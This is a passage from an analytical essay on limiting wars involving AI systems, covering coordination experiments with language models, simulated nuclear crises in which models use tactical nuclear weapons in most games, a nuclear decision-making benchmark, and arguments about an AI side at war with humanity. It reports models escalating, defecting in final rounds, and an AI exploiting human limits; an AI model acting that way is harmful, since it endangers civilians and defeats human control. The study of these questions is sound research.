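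Other evidence for similarity is weaker than it first seemed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models on 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar responses, sometimes sharing long phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still passed the earlier paper's threshold for similarity. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond this baseline, though the critique leaves open whether the hivemind is real. The objection does not apply to Ballestero and colleagues, who counted a match only when two answers named the same thing.

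Training on human text should also give models much in common with people. When told to match on a positive number, the models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment wrote 1 in 79 per cent of cases. In the 1994 experiment on salience, 40 per cent of students trying to match wrote 1. At those rates, a student and a model would both write 1 about 32 per cent of the time (.79 × .40), twice the 16 per cent for two students. When both groups favour the same answer, a person can match a model more easily than they can match another person. The number 1 is a plain endpoint, and "no physical attack" and "nobody dies" are similarly simple. A line that people recognise from habit or recent experience is riskier to rely on. A system trained without human text might not pick even the endpoints.

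Telling a model that it faces a person may not be enough. When Ballestero and colleagues did so, the models' written reasoning referred to a human partner, but copies of the same model agreed about as often as before. Aharon and colleagues got a larger effect by telling models which city the partner came from and what kind of preference to consider.

### Finding a line and keeping to it

Models that are similarly good at finding a common answer can differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Their coordination scores all fell between .62 and .85, but their cooperation rates in games like the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

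They also behaved differently in the last round, when a player can no longer punish a betrayal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. An enemy directed by a system like Gemini 3 Pro might respect a limit for months and break it as soon as the war seemed about to end.

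A government cannot assume that a new version of an AI system will behave like the old one. OpenAI's small models cooperated 50 per cent of the time in one generation and 1.5 per cent in a later one, while Google's became more cooperative. These results come from abstract games played for points, in which no model had to give up territory or accept losses. They are still a reason to test separately whether a system can name a limit and whether it will keep to one.

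### Models in simulated nuclear crises

War simulations address that second question more directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the enemy's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw these options described in words, with no numbers to show their severity.

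Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Tactical weapons are for military targets in or near the fighting, while a strategic attack would hit the enemy's capital and population. Full strategic war occurred in only three games, all with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

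He concludes that the models put the important line between tactical and strategic nuclear use. People have put it before any nuclear use. GPT-5.2's conduct supports this reading. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold only 17 per cent of the time. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game, but described its strikes as strictly limited to military targets and never chose all-out war. Claude threatened strategic attack in 64 per cent of its games but never launched one.

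If Payne is right, an AI power and a human government could both intend to limit a war and still stop at different lines. The AI power might fire a small nuclear weapon at an airfield and believe it had kept to the limit, while the government would see the strike as ending the restraint on using nuclear weapons that had lasted since 1945.

But Payne also reports that all three models treated the first nuclear use as different in kind from conventional war. They evidently recognised this older limit and crossed it because they expected to gain. In terms of the six tests, the models could still recognise the nuclear limit, but they did not find the disadvantage of keeping to it acceptable.

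He offers several explanations. Models do not feel the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis, and their training text includes Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable. Perhaps the human taboo would also fail under the kind of pressure the game applied.

### What a simulation can show about real conduct

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A threat of strategic attack counted in full only once one side had used a tactical weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models could see the results of earlier turns and learn that escalation brought gains. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count dead civilians.

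Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario the models read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat meant the end of the regime and that "all options must be considered". A model that fires a nuclear weapon after reading this may be following its instructions. The result is still useful, because a government in a crisis could describe its position in much the same way.

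The simulated accidents are a further problem. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents could only make actions more severe, and counts 46 of them. Accidents caused two of the three strategic wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Since the step above a nuclear threat was a tactical strike, an accident could also turn a threat into a strike, crossing the line that people care about most.

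The headline figure of 95 per cent covers every step from the first tactical strike upwards, including two that are only threats. It is also a percentage of games, and the two players together made about 31 choices per game (329 turns across 21 games, with two choices per turn). If every choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of crossing the tactical threshold, 96 per cent of games would include a crossing (1 − .9³¹). Choices in a real game affect one another, but the arithmetic shows how a fairly rare act can appear in nearly every game.

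Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings and that newer models may behave differently. No people played the same game, so he can only compare the models with historical leaders, who faced different rules and real deaths. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-5.2's change came from the deadline itself.

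For these reasons, the simulation is poor evidence of how often an AI system would use nuclear weapons, but better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on the situation. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it was safe.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half of the scenarios are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises one of nine nuclear-armed states and chooses between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force.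 The researchers varied the countries, added sentences to some versions and asked each version five times with the options in random order, collecting about 380,000 answers.

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. These results agree with Payne's on threats but differ sharply on use. The two studies mostly tested different model versions, but both included GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical threshold in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament.

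Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. The benchmark asks for a single piece of advice and nothing happens afterwards, while each of Payne's games involves many choices. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, about 47 per cent of games with 31 choices would include it. That is well below 95 per cent, so the rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's rules, his deadlines and the way two players provoke each other over many turns.

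The benchmark gives little support to Payne's reading that models regard tactical nuclear weapons as an extension of ordinary war. Some versions of a scenario said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, while others raised a tactical strike. If Payne's reading were right, the tactical version should have drawn more nuclear answers. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant for only two of the eight models, DeepSeek and ERNIE. DeepSeek's nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points with the strategic version and by 5.4 with the tactical one, the opposite of the expected pattern.

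But this is a weak test, because the answer options did not distinguish tactical from strategic nuclear use, and most of the nuclear answers were threats. The safest conclusion is that models readily threaten nuclear attack, but whether they carry it out depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the decision.

Models that pick the same flowers and numbers still differ on escalation, where 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. A single model's answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An enemy that knows what a model usually recommends may therefore still be wrong about a particular case.

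The answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Nuclear threats and use together made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since a quarter of the reviewed answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The language a model reasons in may also affect its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared Japanese with English, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

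The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier US-China war game without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Neither that game nor the benchmark included a question about where an enemy would stop.

### An experiment on the four limits

A direct test would extend Schelling's contest about nuclear limits to AI models. People and models would read about the same war, and each would name the line they expected the enemy to respect, scoring only if the enemy named it too. The first round would be open-ended, because listing options makes each of them more conspicuous. The second would offer the four candidate limits and "no limit" in random order, so that the models' tendency to pick the first option would not favor any one answer.

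The human players should be officers and officials from rival states, and the models should come from developers in those states. Some rounds would pair two people, and others would pair a person with a model, two copies of the same model, or two different models. In some versions one side would have more compute or more to lose from a particular limit. The researcher would also repeat the questions in each side's language.

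The main result would be three coordination indices, one within each group and one between them. Suppose the answers came out as follows. (These figures are invented.)

| Line named | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **No physical attack** | 20% | 60% |
| **No attack on people** | 50% | 15% |
| **No attack beyond a territory** | 20% | 10% |
| **No first strike on data centres** | 5% | 10% |
| **No limit** | 5% | 5% |

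Two people would pick the same option about 34 per cent of the time, and two models about 40 per cent. A person and a model would match only 22 per cent of the time, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from random choice among five options.

The details would also help a government choose a line. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that an enemy AI system wants a limited war. If the government stops at its own favourite line, sparing people, the chance that the enemy does the same is .9 × .15, or about 14 per cent. If it stops at the models' favourite, the chance is .9 × .60, or 54 per cent, just above the belief threshold of one half in Goldstein's table. This works only if the enemy does not likewise switch to the government's favourite, so the experiment should also show some players the other group's earlier answers and ask them to choose again.

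The researcher would have to decide what counts as one participant. A thousand runs of one model show how that model answers but provide little evidence about AI systems in general. To draw a general conclusion, the researcher should count each model once. A government that knows which model its enemy uses would instead want the thousand runs of that model. A later stage should last an uncertain number of rounds and let players gain by breaking the limit they had named.

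None of these studies ran this experiment, and quite possibly nobody has. Ballestero and colleagues had people match only people and models match only models. Aharon and colleagues combined the two groups' answers, but their questions were about prizes and days of the week. Payne and the benchmark dealt with war but measured how far models would escalate. The proposed experiment would need no new technology, and the part that involves only models could be finished in days. Recruiting officers from rival states would take much longer, but theirs are the answers that no existing study can replace.

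## Limits between parties that share no human culture

The language models in those experiments had all learned from human writing, so they had read about what coastlines and nuclear weapons mean to people. An AI power might have much less in common with its enemy. Goldstein argues that limits depend on how alike the two sides are, and that an AI system at war with humanity might have few of the things that human enemies spare when they fight each other.

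### What an AI side might lack

Goldstein starts by asking whether the victim of a breach can answer in kind, which is the question behind the two-sided test. Human enemies usually can, because both sides have cities, prisoners and civilians. Tit for tat, or treating an opponent as it has just treated you, also depends on this similarity, because a side must work out which of its own acts corresponds to what the enemy did.

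An AI side may offer few such counterparts. A general-purpose AI system could fight as easily as it could keep accounts, so there may be no AI civilians for people to spare in return for the safety of their own. The AI side may have no homes or farms, and its machines may be in human cities, where bombing them would kill people nearby. Human armies grow weaker the farther they go from home, which helps keep distant countries at peace, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Germs cannot infect software, and he suggests that nuclear weapons might threaten AI no more than other weapons do. The first war between humans and AI would also have no precedents.

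The AI side might well have civilians, but its enemy could not pick them out. The law protects human civilians because of what they are doing, even though most of them could fire a rifle. An AI system that keeps hospital records could earn protection in the same way. But a human recruit trains for months and then wears a uniform, while chips can switch from keeping hospital records to steering drones in minutes, with no outward change.

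People would also have something to offer. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it exists, so an AI side would probably value its compute, its electricity and the copies of its weights. People could agree to spare some of these if the AI side spared their cities. This would be harder to sustain than a like-for-like exchange, because nobody knows how many data centres would be a proportionate answer to the destruction of a town. The claim about territory is weaker still, since the chips sit in buildings that people can find and hit.

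Goldstein is right about disease, and this may be the most dangerous difference on his list. Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who could not retaliate with it, and an AI side could likewise release a pathogen without risking infection itself. Its main reason to hold back might be that it still needed people, for instance to run power stations. Nuclear weapons would threaten an AI side too, because a blast destroys data centres as well as houses. An AI system may have more reason than people to fear a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can disable electronics over a wide area while killing few people directly.

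Most of these differences disappear when two AI systems fight each other. Both need chips and electricity, neither can catch a disease, and each can delete the other's weights, so each can make most of the attacks the other can. The lack of precedent remains, as does the danger to people who live near the machines. The two systems could still be badly matched if one ran as thousands of small copies and the other as a single large model at one site. Goldstein's argument is about differences between the parties, so two similar AI systems may be better able to limit a war with each other than either would be to limit a war with people.

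### Making the sides more alike

Goldstein proposes ways to create the missing counterparts before a war. The boldest is to give AI systems their own state, perhaps in Antarctica. They would then have a homeland to lose, and a war could centre on its borders instead of spreading everywhere.

His own account of why bargains fail gives a reason for doubt, because it holds that a bargain is hard to keep if it makes one side stronger. He cites the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground gains a military advantage. Giving up land with enough chips and electricity to support an AI state would likewise strengthen the AI side. If the AI side kept all its compute in the new state, people might destroy it in one attack, but if it kept copies elsewhere, people would have little reason to treat the border as the edge of the war.

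A clear split between civilian and military AI would be cheaper, and governments could begin it now by running the two on separate models at separate sites that inspectors could visit. The split would also help in a war between states, because an attacker could tell which data centres served the army. In a war against an AI enemy, however, sparing civilian systems would gain people nothing if the military systems did not care what happened to the civilian ones.

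Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems physical or even partly biological bodies, so that the same weapons would threaten both sides. But a system with a copy of its weights elsewhere would lose a body roughly as a driver loses a car. Some of his other ideas, such as trade with AI systems and political rights for them, would make peace more valuable without supplying a line to stop at. (He also revives an old proposal for a published price list for damage.)

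Goldstein would like developers to build AI systems that think in very different ways, because such systems would find it harder to combine against people. This remedy works against the others, because it would also make it harder for two warring AI factions to find a limit they both recognise. The people living around their data centres would suffer as a result.

### Choosing the same option without shared names

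Even if the remedies fail and two enemies share no names, customs or history, they may be able to stop at the same line if something in the structure of their situation makes that line stand out.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn its payoff only if they pull the same one. If all ten levers pay 1 and have no labels, the players can only guess, and they match a tenth of the time. If one lever pays .9 instead, players who guess among the other nine earn about .11 on average, while players who both pull the odd lever earn .9. Making one option slightly worse thus raises the players' average payoff from .1 to .9, because that option is the only one each can single out without a name for it. The odd lever would still be the better choice if it paid .12.

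When no option stands out at the start, the players' own moves can make one stand out. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players who want the same outcome and meet repeatedly. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain how the method works with three options. Each player first picks at random. If they match, which happens a third of the time, they keep that choice. If they don't, only one option remains untried, so both choose it in the second round and match for certain. Two options are harder because after a miss each has been tried by one player, so neither stands out. The players have to keep guessing, but the chance that they still haven't matched after five rounds is only about 3 per cent.

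Haller and Crawford also describe players who deliberately make a worse move early on, hoping to create a useful precedent. A government does much the same when it leaves one strike unanswered to show where it wants the war to stop. But an enemy might exploit that restraint, whereas the players in the model wouldn't exploit each other's sacrifices because they have identical preferences.

Goyal and Janssen object that players cannot tell from a precedent which rule produced it. Two players who have matched once would match again if both repeated the move or if both switched. Language can cause the same problem. If one player has a word that means "top" until a certain date and "bottom" afterwards, then after that date each player does the same thing as before in its own terms and accuses the other of changing. Similarly, two enemies who have spared power stations all winter may find in spring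 that one was following the rule "no power stations" and the other "no power stations in winter". Goyal and Janssen conclude that players usually need one convention already in place before they can build another.

Computer scientists later ran into the same problem. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that a game's structure can leave players with several equally good but incompatible plans, such as repeating and switching. They added a tie-breaking rule and showed that it works if every player uses it, but conceded that an arbitrary tie-break is the kind of prior arrangement that strangers lack.

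People can also overlook an odd option, or doubt that others will see it. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, gave players a disc with two black and three white sectors, and turned and flipped it at random between choices so that players couldn't use "top" or "left" to pick out a sector. In one version the black sectors were apart, and the odd sector was the single white one between them. When people had to match a partner, 11 of 30 chose it, compared with 17 of 30 who had to match their own earlier choice.

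In a harder version, the black sectors were side by side and the odd sector was the white one opposite them. When trying to match a partner, 4 of 30 people chose the odd sector and 18 chose a black one. Picking the odd sector would have matched about 13 per cent of the time, and picking one of the two black sectors about 30 per cent (18/30 × 1/2), so players who had spotted the odd sector would have done better to ignore it. Similarly, a subtle limit in war won't work if the enemy has not noticed it.

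### What separately trained agents do

AI agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves tend to develop private codes. Hu and colleagues tested such agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The agents scored about 24 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.5 with agents trained the same way in separate runs. One agent named a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

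Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, randomly relabels a game's interchangeable parts, which in Hanabi are the colours, for each player, so that an agent cannot rely on arbitrary names. When separately trained agents played Hanabi together, their score rose to 15.3, and to 22.1 when they had also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a conventional one. Removing arbitrary codes therefore helped the agents work both with one another and with people.

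These agents still had much in common, because their designers had agreed on a training method. Technical differences within that method seem to matter little. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 22 versions of Other-Play on another cooperative card game and discarded the eleven whose agents played poorly even with their training partners. Agents from the other eleven scored 4.85 with partners from a different version and 4.89 with separately trained partners from their own. Other-Play also needs someone to tell the agent which parts of the game are interchangeable, although agents in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) worked this out themselves and coordinated better. Enemies are unlikely to agree on how to train their systems, and each may see different things as interchangeable.

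Language models bring human associations to such games, which can do harm when the associations differ. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one model saw whether a hidden animal was a cat or a dog. It could signal to its partner by switching on a light and keep the whole prize, or give up half of it to remove a wall and show the partner the animal. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each treated its own code as the usual one. Removing the wall was the safe choice because it needed no code. In war, a pause in the bombing may likewise be a poor signal to an enemy who attaches another meaning to pauses.

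Hayler and colleagues also ran a lever game in which two levers stood out, one because it paid 1.01 and the other because it was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, and the other models switched between the two. Two sides can therefore fail to settle on the same line when one line stands out by custom and another by structure, which leaves them worse off than if only one of those lines existed.

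Newer models do far better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would play well with unfamiliar programs, and gave them two hours to test and revise. In one kitchen of a cooperative cooking game, where partners had to settle on a code during play, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points together, compared with 23 for the best of four earlier methods. Programs by models from different companies also worked together, and the strongest models were usually the best matched.

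The result depended on the models' goal. When Chirra and colleagues told them to maximise their score with their own copies, the stronger models wrote programs that lost more points when paired with unfamiliar partners. An AI faction that prepares only to work with itself could thus become harder for an enemy to predict as it grows more capable. All of these games are cooperative, so no player can gain by breaking a common plan.

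### Lines that need no shared custom

In war, the limits that correspond to the odd lever are those that stand out whatever names the two sides use. One is zero, which exists in any count of deaths, missiles or destroyed chips, while a limit of 100 looks special only to those who count in tens. The present position also stands out, because both sides can see where the armies are and which weapons each has used so far, and neither has to move to get there. Physical discontinuities stand out too, such as a coast or the enormous gap in energy between a chemical and a nuclear explosion.

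Limits that rest on custom should work less well. The 38th parallel was the border in Korea before the war, but a line of latitude would have no special meaning to a party that does not divide the globe into degrees. Similarly, a red cross on a hospital roof protects the hospital only if the attacker knows what the sign means.

Even the structural lines need some common ground. A limit of "none" requires a shared category, and a party that did not class mustard gas with chlorine would not understand "no gas". The present position changes as the war goes on, and two enemies may remember different moments as the one that counted. A striking event can help them pick the same one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents facing several interchangeable options should settle on whatever both are attending to at the time. Two armies might settle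 on the river where an offensive happened to stall.

Each of the four candidate limits contains some structure and some custom.

| Limit | What should survive without shared culture | What rests on custom |
|---|---|---|
| **No physical attack** | Zero, and the difference between hitting a machine and sending it data | The belief that digital attack is milder |
| **No attack on people** | "Nobody dies" | Who counts as a civilian |
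| **No attack beyond a territory** | A coast, or the present front | A border that exists only on maps |
| **No first strike on data centres** | The present position, until somebody strikes | What counts as a data centre, and which attack came first |

A ban on physical attack and the rule that nobody dies should be the easiest to recognise, because each sets the limit at zero and relies on a difference that any sensor could detect. A territorial limit comes next if it follows a coast. The rule about data centres comes last, because computing sites range from a cupboard of servers to a campus the size of a town, and the parties can apply the word "first" only if they agree on what has already happened.

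Between two states, the civilian rule is the better way to protect people because it can survive an accident. The stricter rule is easier for parties without a common culture to recognise, but the first death would still break it. Even if an AI side recognised both this rule and the ban on physical attack, it might have no use for either, since neither protects its weights.

### Concepts that AI systems may share

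All this may exaggerate how foreign an AI system would be. A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) surveys evidence that networks' representations are becoming more alike. As vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, although one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. Huh and colleagues suggest that both are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

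If some distinctions come from the world itself and not from human culture, two AI systems with different makers might both separate people from machines, or land from water. They might even separate soldiers from civilians, since the two groups behave differently.

According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers disagree about what models' representations are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with similar representations still reasoned differently. On its similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, trained models scored .612 and untrained models with random weights scored .864. Much of the similarity therefore comes from shared design, and training made the models less alike. Two AI powers that used different designs might have less in common than today's models do.

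The philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) matters more for war. If a system has applied a concept only to soldiers, the concept might mean "soldier" or "soldier or armed robot", and the system's past answers cannot show which. The paper cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a technical challenge to the original claim, as a sign that this ambiguity may have practical consequences. Two AI systems could agree about every case in peacetime and disagree about the first new kind of target. Shared concepts also do not determine which line an enemy will choose, because both sides may understand coasts, borders and rivers equally well and still choose different ones.

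A stronger consideration is that an AI system that knows human history can use limits that humans recognize without caring about them, just as a visitor to Britain drives on the left. Chirra and colleagues' results in the card game Hanabi show how well this can work. They paired Claude Fable 5.1's programs with a bot that follows conventions written by human players. The programs scored 14.87 with the bot, and 20.25 once the model had read a description of the conventions, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself.

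Two AI factions could do the same. They might not value borders, but if both had learned from human text, each would know that the other knows where the borders are. Human maps might also be the only ones they share. This shared knowledge could become less useful if they later learned mainly from their own play, as the Hanabi agents with private codes did.

An AI system that knows where people will stop also knows how far it can go without provoking them. People would be at a disadvantage because the system could study centuries of their wars, while they would have no record of the system's wars. They would do best to choose a line that stands out by both structure and custom, such as a coast that is also a border, because an enemy could recognise it by either one.

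## Setting a limit in advance and answering a breach

Enemies may overlook a line that both could recognise, so a government that wants to limit a war should make the line stand out before the war begins. It also has to decide how precisely to define the line, how to respond to false reports of a breach, and where to stop after a real one.

### Making the line conspicuous

The simplest step is to announce the line. In the laboratory games, a single non-binding message from one player helped pairs agree more than any other cue, and the other player did not have to reply. In war, however, both governments may announce a line, and two different lines would create two focal points.

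A declaration carries more weight when it cites a precedent. Schelling (1966) gives an example in his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*. American officials under President Dwight Eisenhower had declared nuclear weapons "conventional". In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and pointed out that no nation had used one against another for nineteen years. As long as neither the United States nor China has openly attacked the other's data centres, both could cite that record in a similar declaration.

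Governments can also arrange their data centres so that the limit is visible. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, repeats the advice to build them in remote places and adds that they should be separate from critical military infrastructure. A limit that spares civilian compute works only if the enemy can also tell which sites serve the army. Separate power lines and networks are better evidence of this than a promise, because an army cannot quickly undo them. Delaney also suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what a project is doing. That openness would also make it easier to steal from the project.

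Marking protected places is an older method. In a passage posted on Isegoria, Schelling notes that enemies have usually respected white flags, ambulances and hospitals. An intruder in a hospital's computer network can't see a red cross painted on the roof, so in 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a digital emblem, a signal that marks a server, file or internet address as belonging to a medical service or to the Red Cross. The law already protects these systems, so the emblem would only make the protection easier to notice. Attack software could check for it automatically, which matters if AI systems choose targets faster than people can review them.

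Malicious attackers could also use the emblem to find hospitals, and an army could put it on its own servers. Digital signatures from a trusted authority would make such fakes easier to detect. In October 2024 an international conference of governments and Red Cross societies encouraged the ICRC to continue the work. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on digital emblems. Engineers can write a standard without governments, but states would have to give the emblem legal force, for example by amending an annex to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Even then, the emblem would not protect a hospital's servers from a missile aimed at an army's servers in the same building.

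Ready-made wording could help enemies who decide on a limit in a hurry. The *Digital Ceasefire & De-escalation Handbook* (2026), a working draft, has a chapter on prohibited digital operations that covers internet shutdowns and attacks on internet infrastructure.

### Szilard's price list

The physicist Leo Szilard wanted nuclear powers to publish the penalty for each kind of aggression. Goldstein traces this "price list" to a 1955 article. *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate* (Szilard, 1958) works through an example.

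In a hypothetical crisis, Turkey invades Syria, Russian volunteers invade Turkey, and the United States prepares to use atomic weapons to save its ally. Russia sends Washington a list of ten American cities, each with between half a million and a million people. Russia says that if the United States uses the weapons, it will destroy one of these cities, after four weeks' warning so that everyone can leave. It also says it will tolerate the United States destroying one Russian city of the same size after the same warning.

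In Szilard's scenario, the United States threatens to destroy two Russian cities for each American city destroyed. Russia replies that it will destroy one American city for each Russian one, including the second. If neither side gave way, both countries would eventually lose every city. Szilard thought Russia could safely ignore the American threat, because no sane government would carry it out.

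In an ordinary exchange of reprisals, each side may treat the other's latest strike as a new offence and retaliate again. In Szilard's scenario, Russia promises in advance not to retaliate against an equal reply, so the exchange would end after the second city is destroyed.

In Schelling's summary of the idea, the United States would destroy a Soviet city if the Soviet Union invaded a country on the list, and the penalty would be measured in "population destroyed". The 1958 draft includes four weeks' warning, so the penalty would be the loss of property rather than lives. Anne-Marie Slaughter writes in her introduction to the 2020 edition of Schelling's book that he disagreed with Szilard.

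Goldstein would use such a list to supply the missing counterparts in a war between people and AI systems. People would publish what the AI side would lose for various attacks, perhaps matching each human city to a compute cluster. The exchange rate between chips and cities need not be correct, as long as both sides know it before the first attack, just as drivers need to know which side of the road to use.

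The list still has problems. An AI side could copy its weights elsewhere during the warning period, much as people would leave the cities on Szilard's list, and might then accept losing the cluster in exchange for destroying the city. If an AI side's total compute doubles every year, a cluster that makes up 10 per cent of it today will make up 2.5 per cent in two years, so the list would have to state the compute to be destroyed as a share of the total. Between states, a list of cities would be unlawful even with a warning. A list that matched one military data centre to another would be easier to defend and would leave less doubt about what counts as an equal reply.

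### How precise to be

The dispute over MAIM is largely about how precisely a government has to define a line. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a missile launch is unmistakable and the victim can usually see it coming. AI projects advance gradually, so if the United States moves towards superintelligence, no single step is a clear signal for China to act, and the leading country can keep each step too small to justify an attack.

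Other critics doubt that a rival would notice in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI systems might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within days or weeks. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that spies can count chips and buildings but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost far less to develop than its American rivals.

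Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a usable red line, which a state crosses when a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive digital attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable". Governments can clarify a vague line through continuing talks, and if talks fail, mild sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

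Delaney, who helped write the earlier critique, later collected arguments on both sides. On one side, Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but he thinks it would probably be more aggressive if it knew nobody would shoot. On the other, he notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He puts the chance that threats or attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent.

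Vagueness can help a government that makes a threat, because a cautious rival who is unsure where the line is will stop well short of it. A limit is different because it restrains both sides, and each interprets it for itself. Suppose two enemies have settled on "no serious damage" to data centres. One thinks this permits a power cut of up to an hour, and the other thinks it permits a minute at most. If the first cuts the power for half an hour, it believes it has kept to the limit, but the second sees a breach and retaliates. The first then sees the retaliation as the real breach.

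The critics' complaint about unclear lines is therefore even more serious for a limit than for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for talks also applies to limits, since two governments could meet in peacetime to discuss hard cases, such as the power stations that supply a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja's last resort, sabotage as a message, is much less suitable for limits because the sabotage may itself break the limit.

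A precise line has a drawback too, since it shows an enemy how far they can go without crossing it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling still leans towards precision. He argues that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw a loophole the threatening government had left open.

A government can define a limit exactly while leaving its response to a breach vague. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". This made clear what would count as a breach, but nobody could be sure what "full" meant. Schelling thought the statement made it somewhat more likely that a single atomic explosion in the hemisphere would start a full nuclear war. Soviet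 leaders might not have planned that explosion, so a threat this severe is dangerous when a breach may be an accident or may never have happened.

### Planning for false alarms

Suppose that each side has a 2 per cent chance every month of receiving a false report that the other has broken the limit. Over two years the two sides have 48 such chances between them, so the probability of at least one false report is 1 − .98⁴⁸, or about 62 per cent.

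Most reports could be false even if the sensors never miss a real attack. If the enemy breaks the limit in one month out of 200 on average, the other side will receive about four false reports for every true one. A false report could also come from a third party that wants the two sides to fight. Schelling warned that a desperate decision in a crisis could result from a false alarm or from "somebody's mischief".

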